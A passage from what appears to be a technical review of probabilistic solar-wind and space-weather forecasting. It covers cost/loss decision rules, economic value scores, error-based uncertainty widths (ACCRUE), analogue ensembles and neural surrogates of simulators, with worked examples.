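Suppose a calibrated ensemble gives a 15% chance of a damaging storm tomorrow. A satellite operator can put a spacecraft into safe mode, which protects it from damage but interrupts its service, needlessly if the storm doesn't come. To decide whether 15% is high enough to act on, the operator can use the cost/loss model, which space weather researchers borrowed from meteorology.

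### The cost/loss rule

Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event happens. The event costs $L$ if it strikes an unprotected system, and nothing more if the system is protected. If the event has probability $p$, protecting costs $C$ and doing nothing costs $pL$ on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper when $C < pL$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

For a satellite operator with $C = 1$ and $L = 10$, the threshold is 10%. At a 15% chance, doing nothing costs 1.5 on average and protecting costs 1, so the operator should protect, even though most of these warnings will be false alarms. At a 5% chance, doing nothing costs only 0.5 on average, so the operator should not protect.

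Another user, with $C = 5$ and $L = 10$, should protect only once the chance of the event reaches 50%. If 30 of 100 ensemble members predict the event and the ensemble is reliable, the satellite operator should protect and the second user should not. A single run gives both users the same yes-or-no forecast. If it predicts no event, the satellite operator saves 1 on protection but takes on an average loss of 3. If it predicts the event, the second user spends 5 to avoid an average loss of 3. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026), which applies cost/loss analysis to an index of auroral activity, treats a single run as a probability of either 0 or 1, so every user makes the same choice.

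Unreliable probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. If storms follow 20% of the forecasts that give a 5% chance, the satellite operator will leave the satellite unprotected and lose 2 on average to save the 1 that protection costs. If storms follow only 5% of the forecasts that give a 15% chance, the operator will protect too often, spending 1 each time to avoid an average loss of 0.5. An error changes a decision only when the forecast probability and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold. A forecast of 60% that should have been 40% leads the user with a 50% threshold to the wrong decision, but makes no difference to the satellite operator, who would protect the satellite at either probability.

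Users with very low probability thresholds need large ensembles. An operator who should act at 2%, for example, can't assume it's safe to do nothing when none of the 40 ensemble members predicts the event.

### Potential economic value

Potential economic value measures how much a user saves by following a forecast, compared with what a perfect forecast would save:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{clim}} - E}{E_{\text{clim}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

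Here $E$ is the user's total expense with the forecast. $E_{\text{clim}}$ is the expense of a user who knows only the event's long-run frequency, and so either always protects or never does. $E_{\text{perfect}}$ is the expense of a user who protects only when the event will happen. As with a skill score, a perfect forecast scores 100% and one no better than climatology scores zero.

Owens and Riley illustrate this with an invented series of 16 time steps. The solar wind exceeds 550 km/s in six of them, and its long-run chance of doing so is 25%. A yes/no forecast predicts fast wind six times, scoring four hits and two false alarms, and misses two events. The table compares this forecast with a probability forecast, with expenses in units of $L$.

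| $C/L$ | Climatology | Perfect forecast | Yes/no forecast | Probability forecast | Value of yes/no | Value of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | −100% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | −11% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 | −233% | 0% |

In the first row, a user relying on climatology protects at all 16 steps, which costs 16 × 0.1 = 1.6. A user following the yes/no forecast protects at only six steps, which costs 0.6, but the two missed events cost another 2, for a total of 2.6. The probability is above 10% at 15 of the steps, so a user following it protects at those 15, which costs 1.5.

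Fast wind occurred after 67% of the yes forecasts and 20% of the no forecasts. The yes/no forecast is therefore useful only to users whose $C/L$ lies between 0.20 and 0.67. Users outside that range would do better to rely on climatology instead, which has a value of zero. The large negative values apply only to users who follow the forecast without knowing its record, so they exaggerate the advantage of having a probability.

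Ordinary weather forecasts show the same pattern. For unusually warm temperatures one day ahead, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that a deterministic forecast had value for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and an ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) reports that ECMWF's ensemble had more value than its single high-resolution run at every ratio for forecasts of heavier rain over Europe in summer 2014. The single run had no value for users with very low or very high ratios.

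### Tests on the solar wind

Murray credits a 2014 study by Owens and colleagues with introducing cost/loss analysis to this line of research. Owens and Riley then applied it to their ensemble of 576 displaced paths and to the single three-dimensional run described earlier. They assumed a user who acts when the wind exceeds 410, 489 or 585 km/s. The observed wind has exceeded these speeds 50%, 25% and 10% of the time since 1963.

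In three solar rotations from early 2005, the ensemble was worth more than the single run at every ratio for the lowest threshold, and users with low ratios gained the most. The two forecasts differed less at the higher thresholds. Over 1996 to 2016, the ensemble was worth at least as much as the single run in every case, and users with high ratios, for whom false alarms are expensive, gained the most. Most of that improvement seems to have come from years near solar minimum, although the difference from active years was fairly small.

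This is good evidence that the ensemble's probabilities contain useful information, but the size of the gain is less certain. The two forecasts used different wind models, and some of the gain at high ratios may come from assuming that users follow the single run even when they would do better to ignore it. Owens and Riley kept the negative values because they only wanted to compare the two methods.

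Henley and Pope brought the method to a wider audience in *Cost-loss analysis of ensemble solar wind forecasting* (2017). Hapgood (2018), an editor of the journal *Space Weather*, describes it as a very readable introduction that discusses Owens and Riley's results. Henley and Pope also cover how to fit forecasts to the way each user handles risk, and argue that all forecast centers should use the same measures of forecast quality.

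Edward-Inatimi and colleagues used the same analysis as the last test in their WSA-HUXt calibration. The event was again wind in the top 10% of observed speeds (above 507 km/s in 2020 and 553 km/s in 2023). They compared the unperturbed run with ensembles that had latitude scales from 5 to 20 degrees and longitude scales from 5 to 15 degrees.

In 2023, near solar maximum, the ensemble was more valuable than the single run at every perturbation scale tested. Ensembles with smaller perturbations were slightly more valuable, except to users with high cost-loss ratios.

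In 2020, when the Sun was quiet, neither forecast added much to climatology at any ratio, and the ensemble was generally less valuable than the single run. The researchers had not expected this, because the ensemble had a better CRPS. Ensembles with larger perturbations did much better than the single run for users with high ratios, but their value only approached that of climatology. Such a wide ensemble seldom gives a high probability of fast wind, so these users would hardly ever act and could get the same result without a forecast.

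The 2020 result shows that an improvement in CRPS doesn't guarantee better decisions. It doesn't establish that the single run is the better choice at solar minimum, because wind above the threshold made up only about three weeks of the data, and a few badly timed streams could have decided the comparison.

The researchers advise choosing smaller perturbations when a forecast has to support a clear decision. This seems reasonable for most users, but the results for high ratios suggest it doesn't suit everyone.

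### How a better score can be worth less

The Brier score is closely related to the cost/loss model. Take a group of users with $L = 1$ and ratios $r = C/L$ spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the forecast probability is $p$, everyone with a ratio below $p$ protects. If the event doesn't happen, they waste

$$\int_0^p r\,dr = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

If the event does happen, everyone with a ratio above $p$ suffers the loss, which costs them $1-r$ more than protection would have:

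$$\int_p^1 (1-r)\,dr = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

Each of these amounts is half the corresponding contribution to the Brier score, so the score is twice the average amount that these users spend beyond what they would with a perfect forecast. The CRPS also averages over every event threshold, so Palmer and Richardson interpret its skill score as the overall value of a forecast to users with all possible ratios and thresholds.

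An individual user has one ratio and perhaps one threshold, and a change that helps users as a group can hurt that user. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares of class C (one class below M) and above in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a Brier score of 0.184, which was better than the 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin's. But the Dublin forecast was better for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean one for those with thresholds above 50%. Of these two, the satellite operator with a 10% threshold should therefore have used the Dublin forecast, despite its worse score. NOAA's forecast was better than the Korean one at every threshold, so any user choosing between those two should have used NOAA's.

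The same can happen with the CRPS. Suppose the satellite operator wants to protect against wind above 507 km/s, and the observed speed turns out to be 400 km/s:

| Forecast | Predicted speeds (km/s) | CRPS | Chance above 507 km/s | Operator's expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 470 | 70 km/s | 0% | 0 |
| Ensemble | 380, 400, 420, 440, 520 | 14.4 km/s | 20% | 1 |

The ensemble has a much better CRPS because most of its members are close to the observed speed, but the operator pays for protection because one member is fast. Paying is still the right decision if fast wind follows 20% of such forecasts, but if it follows only 5%, the operator wastes money on average, however good the CRPS is.

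Something similar probably happened in 2020, when the tilts made the ensemble predict speeds above 507 km/s too often. The CRPS covers all speeds, so it could improve while the probabilities at that threshold got worse.

Small differences between users can also change which forecast is better. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared ECMWF's ensemble with a machine learning model, using simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost. The two had similar CRPS values for temperature 15 days ahead, but the machine learning model reduced costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for crops that mild cold can damage. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a change to a thunderstorm forecast that helped users with thresholds of 30% or more and hurt those with thresholds just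 below 30%.

### Limits of the cost/loss model

The basic rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction $s$, the user should act when

$$p > \frac{C}{sL}$$

If safe mode prevents only half the damage, the satellite operator's threshold rises from 10% to 20%.

The rule also requires users to know their costs. An operator who knows only that $L$ is between 5 and 20 times $C$ has a threshold between 5% and 20%. Raeth and Ludwig found no published explicit cost function for any weather-dependent decision, and suggest that the figures are often commercially or politically sensitive. The rule minimizes average expense over many decisions, so an operator who could not survive a single large loss may reasonably act at a lower probability.

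Users also make a series of decisions, and waiting can be better than acting now or doing nothing. Suppose today's forecast gives a 14% chance of a storm in three days, and tomorrow's update has a 20% chance of raising this to 50% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 5%. Protecting the satellite costs the operator 1, and a storm costs 10 if the satellite is unprotected. Doing nothing therefore costs 1.4 on average, while waiting and protecting only if the probability rises costs 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A user who needs several days to prepare can't wait for the update.

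Both solar wind studies assume a user who acts on wind speed alone. Damage to a satellite or power grid also depends on other conditions, including the direction of the magnetic field, so the calculated values apply to hypothetical users.

With an ensemble, users can calculate costs directly for more complicated decisions. If $c(a, y_i)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ when member $i$ turns out to be right, the expected cost over $N$ members is

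$$\bar{c}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(a, y_i)$$

and the user chooses the action with the lowest result. Raeth and Ludwig used this method to choose among 11 possible actions for a wind farm. A power grid operator could do the same with the transformer temperatures from each member of the ensemble that Morley and colleagues extended to the North American grid, provided that the ensemble is reliable for those temperatures.

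## Getting probabilities without running the full model many times

Camporeale and colleagues had two objections to ensembles. First, the computation required grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs and can rule out real-time forecasts. Second, an ensemble depends on an assumed input distribution, and finding a realistic one can take more runs than the forecast itself, as Issan and colleagues' work on the WSA parameters later showed. In a poster, Camporeale tells modelers never to run an ensemble until they have calibrated its parameters with Bayes' rule.

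The computing time needed for many runs matters little for HUXt but a great deal for SWMF, and the problem of the input distribution affects both. A record of the model's past errors can get around the input problem, because the difference between a forecast and what happened already includes the effects of wrong inputs, poor parameter values and missing physics. Forecasters therefore don't have to estimate each effect separately.

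### Learning the width from past errors

Camporeale and colleagues center a bell curve on the model's single output and use past errors to learn how wide the curve should be. They later named this method ACCRUE, for Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimate. The width can differ between forecasts, so a model that does badly in storms can have a wider curve then.

If the observation differs from the model's output by $\varepsilon$ and the curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, the CRPS has an exact formula:

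$$CRPS = \sigma\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. For a solar wind forecast that misses by 50 km/s, the CRPS is 50 km/s if the curve has no width, 39 km/s if $\sigma$ is 20 km/s, 30 km/s if it is 60 km/s and 33 km/s if it is 100 km/s. To find the best width, take the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ and set it to zero:

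$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{|\varepsilon|}{\sqrt{\ln 2}} \approx 1.2\,|\varepsilon|$$

An error of 50 km/s therefore gives a best width of about 60 km/s.

A forecaster who calculated this width for every past case and learned to predict it would get unreliable probabilities. If every width is 1.2 times the error, every observation lies 0.83 standard deviations from the center of its curve, at either the 20th or the 80th percentile. A range meant to contain half of the observations would contain none of them, and a range meant to contain 70% would contain them all.

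### Adding a reliability score

To prevent this, Camporeale and colleagues also score the whole set of past forecasts for reliability. They divide each error by its width to get a scaled error, $\eta = \varepsilon/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$. If the widths are right, $\varepsilon/\sigma$ follows a standard normal distribution, so $\eta$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The reliability score measures how far the actual scaled errors are from that curve:

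$$RS = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[\Phi(\eta) - C(\eta)\right]^2 d\eta, \qquad \Phi(\eta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\mathrm{erf}(\eta)\right]$$

$C(\eta)$ is the fraction of past cases with a scaled error no larger than $\eta$. Lower is better.

Reliability alone isn't enough to determine the widths, because many different sets of widths produce the same scaled errors. A single fixed width can also score well if the errors over the whole record follow a bell curve, even if they are always larger in fast wind than in slow wind. The method therefore minimizes a weighted sum of the two scores:

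$$AR = \beta\,\overline{CRPS} + (1-\beta)\,RS$$

The bar means an average over all cases. The weight $\beta$ is needed because the CRPS has units and the reliability score doesn't. Camporeale and colleagues choose $\beta$ so that the two terms would be equal if both could reach their minimums at the same time.

A small neural network then learns to predict $\sigma$ from the inputs to the original model. It has two hidden layers, with 20 and 5 units, and returns the logarithm of $\sigma$ so that $\sigma$ is always positive. The researchers fit it to 70% of the past cases and stop when the score on the other 30% no longer improves. They train five networks from different random starting points and keep the best one. After that, a probability forecast takes one run of the original model and almost no extra computation.

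Camporeale and Carè (2020), in *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*, compared minimizing the combined score with minimizing the CRPS alone on eight standard data sets, which covered subjects such as house prices and power plant output. The largest gap between forecast probability and observed frequency was 13 to 29 percentage points when the network minimized only the CRPS, and 3 to 20 points with the combined score.

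The results of Camporeale and Carè suggest that accuracy and reliability, which they describe as competing aims, conflict less than that description implies. The combined score gave a CRPS on the test data that was at least as good for all eight data sets. This is expected because the CRPS, averaged over enough cases, is lowest when the widths are correct. The conflict arises when a network is flexible enough to fit individual errors in a limited record. The reliability score probably helps mainly by discouraging this overfitting.

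### Tests on artificial and real data

Camporeale and colleagues first tested the method on artificial observations drawn from bell curves whose widths they knew. In the simplest case, the width tripled steadily across the range of a single input. Trained on only 100 points, the network recovered the width almost exactly, on average over 200 repetitions. It also did well when the width followed a curve, and in a test with five inputs and 10,000 training points.

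The method was then tested on a faulty model whose outputs were either 50% too large or too high by a constant. The network compensated by predicting wider curves. The probabilities remained fairly reliable in the easier tests, but in the hardest one the predicted width became almost constant and the probabilities were clearly wrong.

ACCRUE's first real application was to a model of electron density in the plasmasphere, a region of cold, dense plasma around Earth. The model uses 178 inputs that describe recent geomagnetic activity and solar radio brightness, and its developers had trained and tested it on about 400,000 measurements from NASA's THEMIS spacecraft. ACCRUE gave almost perfectly reliable probabilities. The uncertainty increased with distance from Earth and was greatest on magnetic field lines that cross the equator about six Earth radii out.

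Camporeale and colleagues also applied the method to a formula that predicts the amplitude of chorus waves from location and Kp. They compared its predictions with 213,937 one-minute measurements from the Van Allen Probes in 2015 and 2016, which the formula's developers had not used. The largest difference between forecast probability and observed frequency was about 7 percentage points, at a forecast probability of 50%. The widths were greatest during storms and in the hours before local noon.

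These are good results, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The researchers calculated the chorus wave reliability over the whole data set, including the cases they used for training. Splitting one-minute data at random also puts neighboring minutes, with nearly the same errors, in both the training and validation sets. Testing on a later year would show how reliable the widths are in new conditions.

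Both quantities are important inputs to the radiation belt ensembles described earlier, so ACCRUE could also supply the input distributions for them. For example, the chorus wave widths could replace the assumption that wave amplitude depends only on Kp.

### What a bell curve around one run leaves out

Forecast errors often lack the symmetry of a bell curve. If a model predicts a solar wind speed of 300 km/s, the real speed is more likely to be 500 km/s than 100 km/s. *Multi-Hour Ahead Dst Index Prediction Using Multi-Fidelity Boosted Neural Networks* (2022) applies ACCRUE to forecasts of Dst and includes a graphical check of whether the scaled errors follow a bell curve.

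*Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions* (Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two lopsided distributions. They tested it on one-hour temperature forecasts for Denver's airport, using data from 2022 for training and the first half of 2023 for testing. The original forecasts had an average error of 1.15 °C. The new method reduced the CRPS to 0.83 °C, but so did two simpler methods that built a distribution from past errors using only the forecast temperature. The network's extra inputs (humidity, wind and pressure) barely improved the CRPS here. Extra inputs could matter more for geomagnetic storms, where errors vary more with conditions. Bandy and colleagues plan to try the method on Dst, where they particularly want to address forecasts that are too weak.

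In a test with artificial errors whose distribution had a different shape from the assumed one, the 50% ranges were accurate but the 95% ranges tended to be too narrow. This matters for severe storms because a warning often depends on the tail of the distribution.

ACCRUE also does not correct bias. Suppose a model's speeds are 40 km/s too high on average, with random errors of 60 km/s. When it predicts 500 km/s, a symmetric curve of any width centered there gives a 50% chance of exceeding 500 km/s, but the true chance is 25%. Subtracting the average error first would correct the bias in this example, but not a bias that changes with conditions.

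The method handles one quantity at a time, so it can't show which errors occur together. If it gives a 50% chance of fast wind at noon and a 50% chance at 6 p.m., the chance of fast wind at both times could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Like post-processing, it also doesn't produce a simulated solar wind that a CME could travel through.

Finally, the method needs a long record of errors from the same version of the model. An upgrade that changes the errors makes the old record less useful, and even a long record contains few severe storms.

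### Learning from similar days

Another way to get a probability from past data is to find times when conditions resembled today's and see what happened next. The members of this "analogue ensemble" are past events, not model runs. Weather forecasters widely used analogues before they had computer models, but the approach worked poorly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Owens, Riley and Horbury (2017), in *Probabilistic Solar Wind and Geomagnetic Forecasting Using an Analogue Ensemble*, expected it to work better for the solar wind.

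An analogue ensemble method compares the last few hours of measurements near Earth with every earlier period in a record of about 60 years. It keeps the periods with the smallest mean squared difference, called analogues, and uses what followed each one as an ensemble member. There are usually 100 of them. On 11 June 2003, for example, the solar wind was blowing at about 600 km/s and slowing down. The median of the analogues also slowed down, whereas a persistence forecast would have stayed at 600 km/s and a climatological forecast at 433 km/s.

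Owens and colleagues chose the settings for their analogue forecasts using data from the first half of 2003. A comparison window of 6 to 12 hours worked best, because longer patterns have fewer close matches. Speed forecasts improved when the analogues matched in density as well as speed. Using more than 100 analogues made the forecasts worse because it included less similar periods.

Owens, Riley and Horbury then made a forecast for every day from 1996 to 2014. For speed, persistence was better than the analogue median for the first five hours and worse after that. The median's advantage over climatology faded after about four days. One day ahead, the full ensemble had more economic value than persistence at every speed threshold and cost-loss ratio they tested. For density, the ensemble had less value than persistence at the highest threshold.

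Forecasts of the north-south magnetic field, which largely controls a storm's strength, were useful for only six or seven hours. That is still longer than the hour or less of warning from L1. Forecasts of Kp and Dst were useful for about four days.

The test gave the method a small advantage over a real forecast, because the analogues could come from after the forecast date as well as before. A more basic limit is that measurements near Earth show no sign of a CME that left the Sun an hour ago, so the ensemble includes CMEs only as often as they followed similar conditions in the past.

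Taking the median also smooths out rapid changes in the solar wind. Simon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analog ensemble forecasts of solar wind parameters*, extended the method to data at intervals shorter than an hour. They combined the members according to how much the wind fluctuates on different timescales, which preserved the fluctuations in the final forecast.

### Combining analogues with a model

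An analogue method can also use what a model predicts. The approach that da Silva and colleagues developed for WSA, mentioned earlier for its reliable probabilities, looks for past forecasts that resemble the current one. They based it on two things that NOAA forecasters told them they check: how well the model has matched recent measurements, and what it predicts next. It has four steps:

1. Describe the current situation by the measured wind speeds of the last 12 hours, the model's predictions for those same hours, and its predictions from now until the target time.
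2. Find the 275 most similar situations among about 16,000 from 2010 to 2020.
3. Take the model's error at the target time in each of those cases and add it to the current prediction.
4. Fit a skewed bell curve to the results, giving more weight to closer matches.

This method corrects the model's bias as well as turning its single prediction into a distribution. In May 2010, WSA predicted a fast solar wind stream three days ahead. Its predictions in similar past situations had been about 100 km/s too high, so the method centered the distribution at a lower speed. The distribution was also wider while the stream was arriving and narrower once the model and the measurements agreed again.

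Averaged over all possible ranges, the share of observations inside the stated range was wrong by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on lead time, far less than with the fixed bell curve mentioned earlier. The mean of the new distribution also had smaller root-mean-square errors than WSA alone:

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead | 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSA alone | 105 km/s | 103 km/s | 108 km/s | 115 km/s |
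| Mean of the new distribution | 71 km/s | 87 km/s | 93 km/s | 100 km/s |

Assuming that the solar wind repeats its speed from 27 days earlier gives an error of 95 km/s. WSA alone had a larger error at every lead time, but the corrected forecast was better than the 27-day assumption up to five days ahead.

The reliability figures are probably slightly optimistic, because da Silva and colleagues chose the number of neighbors and the 12-hour window by testing reliability on the same 11 years. The 275 neighbors also contain less information than 275 independent cases, because many are consecutive six-hour steps from the same event. For each forecast, the researchers did leave out similar cases from within one solar rotation, which prevents the most obvious overlap.

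The method also works with other solar wind models, but building an archive of the same length with Enlil, at one run a day, would take roughly 190,000 processor hours. Using archived operational forecasts would need no extra processor time, but they come from several versions of the model.

### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

A surrogate is a fast statistical or neural model trained on examples of a slow simulator's output to imitate the simulator. HUXt, by contrast, is fast because it simplifies the physics. The polynomial that Jivani and colleagues fitted to about 200 solar wind runs is a simple surrogate for a single output. Neural networks can imitate a whole simulation as it develops in time.

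Holmberg, Zaitsev and colleagues tried this with Vlasiator, a model of near-Earth space, in *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026). Unlike an MHD model, Vlasiator tracks how many ions move at each velocity at every point, which lets it simulate processes that a fluid model misses. Even in two spatial dimensions, simulating one second takes 6,400 processor cores four to five minutes. An hour would take about 1.7 million core hours, which makes an ordinary ensemble infeasible.

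The training data came from four 800-second Vlasiator runs. All four had a steady solar wind of 750 km/s with a southward magnetic field, and only the density differed between runs, ranging from 0.5 to 2 ions per cubic centimeter. The researchers trained the surrogates on the first 12 minutes of each run and tested them on the last minute.

Each surrogate is a neural network that takes the two most recent states of the simulated region, one second apart, and predicts the next. It then uses that prediction as an input for the following second. The probabilistic version also adds random numbers inside the network at each step, so repeated forecasts from the same starting point differ. Five of these forecasts make up an ensemble. In the last stages of training, the researchers added the CRPS to the quantity the network minimizes, to make the ensemble's spread more realistic.

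On one graphics processor, the deterministic surrogate was about 160 times faster than Vlasiator on 100 processors, and the five-member ensemble was about 20 times faster. Part of the gain comes from leaving out the detailed ion velocities. The deterministic surrogate still ran slower than real time, taking 1.67 seconds to predict one second. A version with three-second steps accumulated less error in most cases and would run almost twice as fast as real time if each step takes the same time to compute.

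The researchers scored the forecasts at lead times of up to 30 seconds. For most quantities, the forecasts had a better CRPS and a lower ensemble-mean error than persistence at every lead time. The exception was one component of the electric field, which is close to zero in most of the region. At a lead time of 30 seconds, its error was larger than that of persistence. Adding the CRPS to the training improved both scores, although some of the gain may have come from training for longer.

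The ensemble's spread was only 0.2 to 0.3 times its error, whereas a calibrated ensemble would have a ratio of one. With a ratio of 0.25 and normally distributed errors, a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes would contain only about 38%. The spread was largest in the thin layers where magnetic fields reconnect, which are the hardest to predict. The spread is therefore more useful for showing where the surrogate is least certain than for giving probabilities.

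Even a perfect ratio would not make this a probability forecast for the real magnetosphere. Vlasiator is deterministic, and the surrogate's spread represents uncertainty about what Vlasiator would have calculated. It doesn't include errors in the solar wind measurements or in Vlasiator's physics. If the three sources of error are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{inputs}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{surrogate}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{structural}}^2$$

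A forecaster could estimate the first term by running the surrogate on many versions of the solar wind, as Morley and colleagues did with SWMF. The four training runs are not enough for that, because none of them includes a change in the solar wind. Estimating the third term requires a comparison with real measurements, and making a surrogate imitate the simulator more closely cannot reduce it.

### Choosing between the methods

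| Method | Computing cost | Data needed | Joint scenarios | Storms unlike any on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | One full run per member | Realistic input distributions | Yes, each member is a complete simulation | Can simulate them, but with untested inputs and physics |
| Error-based width (ACCRUE) | One run and a small network | A long record of the model's errors | No | The width is a guess |
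| Analogues from measurements | A database search | Decades of measurements | Yes, for quantities measured near Earth | No close match exists |
| Analogues from past forecasts | One run and a database search | About a decade of runs from one model | Not if each lead time has its own curve | Few relevant past errors |
| Ensemble from a surrogate | Expensive training, then cheap runs | Simulations of many different conditions | Yes, for the outputs it imitates | Possible if the simulator has run similar storms |

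For a single quantity, such as solar wind speed three days ahead, a method based on past errors is hard to beat if an archive of those errors exists. It accounts for the model's structural error, which an ensemble of runs from one model leaves out. Forecasting how a CME will travel through an uncertain solar wind, or how long a power grid will stay under stress, requires complete scenarios from an ensemble or a surrogate.

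Forecasters can combine these methods, but they have to avoid counting the same error twice. Suppose past wind speed forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 100 km/s, and an ensemble with perturbed inputs has a standard deviation of 70 km/s. The past errors already include the effect of wrong inputs. If the remaining error is independent of the input error, it is $\sqrt{100^2-70^2}$, or about 71 km/s. Giving each member an error distribution with the full 100 km/s standard deviation would make the forecast too wide, with a standard deviation of 122 km/s.

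An unprecedented storm is difficult for every method, but some give more warning than others. An analogue search measures how similar its best match is, so a forecaster can see when there is no good precedent. ACCRUE's network returns a width for any input and doesn't indicate when the input is beyond its training data. A surrogate can fail in the same way, but its developers can extend its training with simulated storms more extreme than any on record. It would then reproduce any errors the simulator makes for such storms, and there would be no measurements to reveal them.
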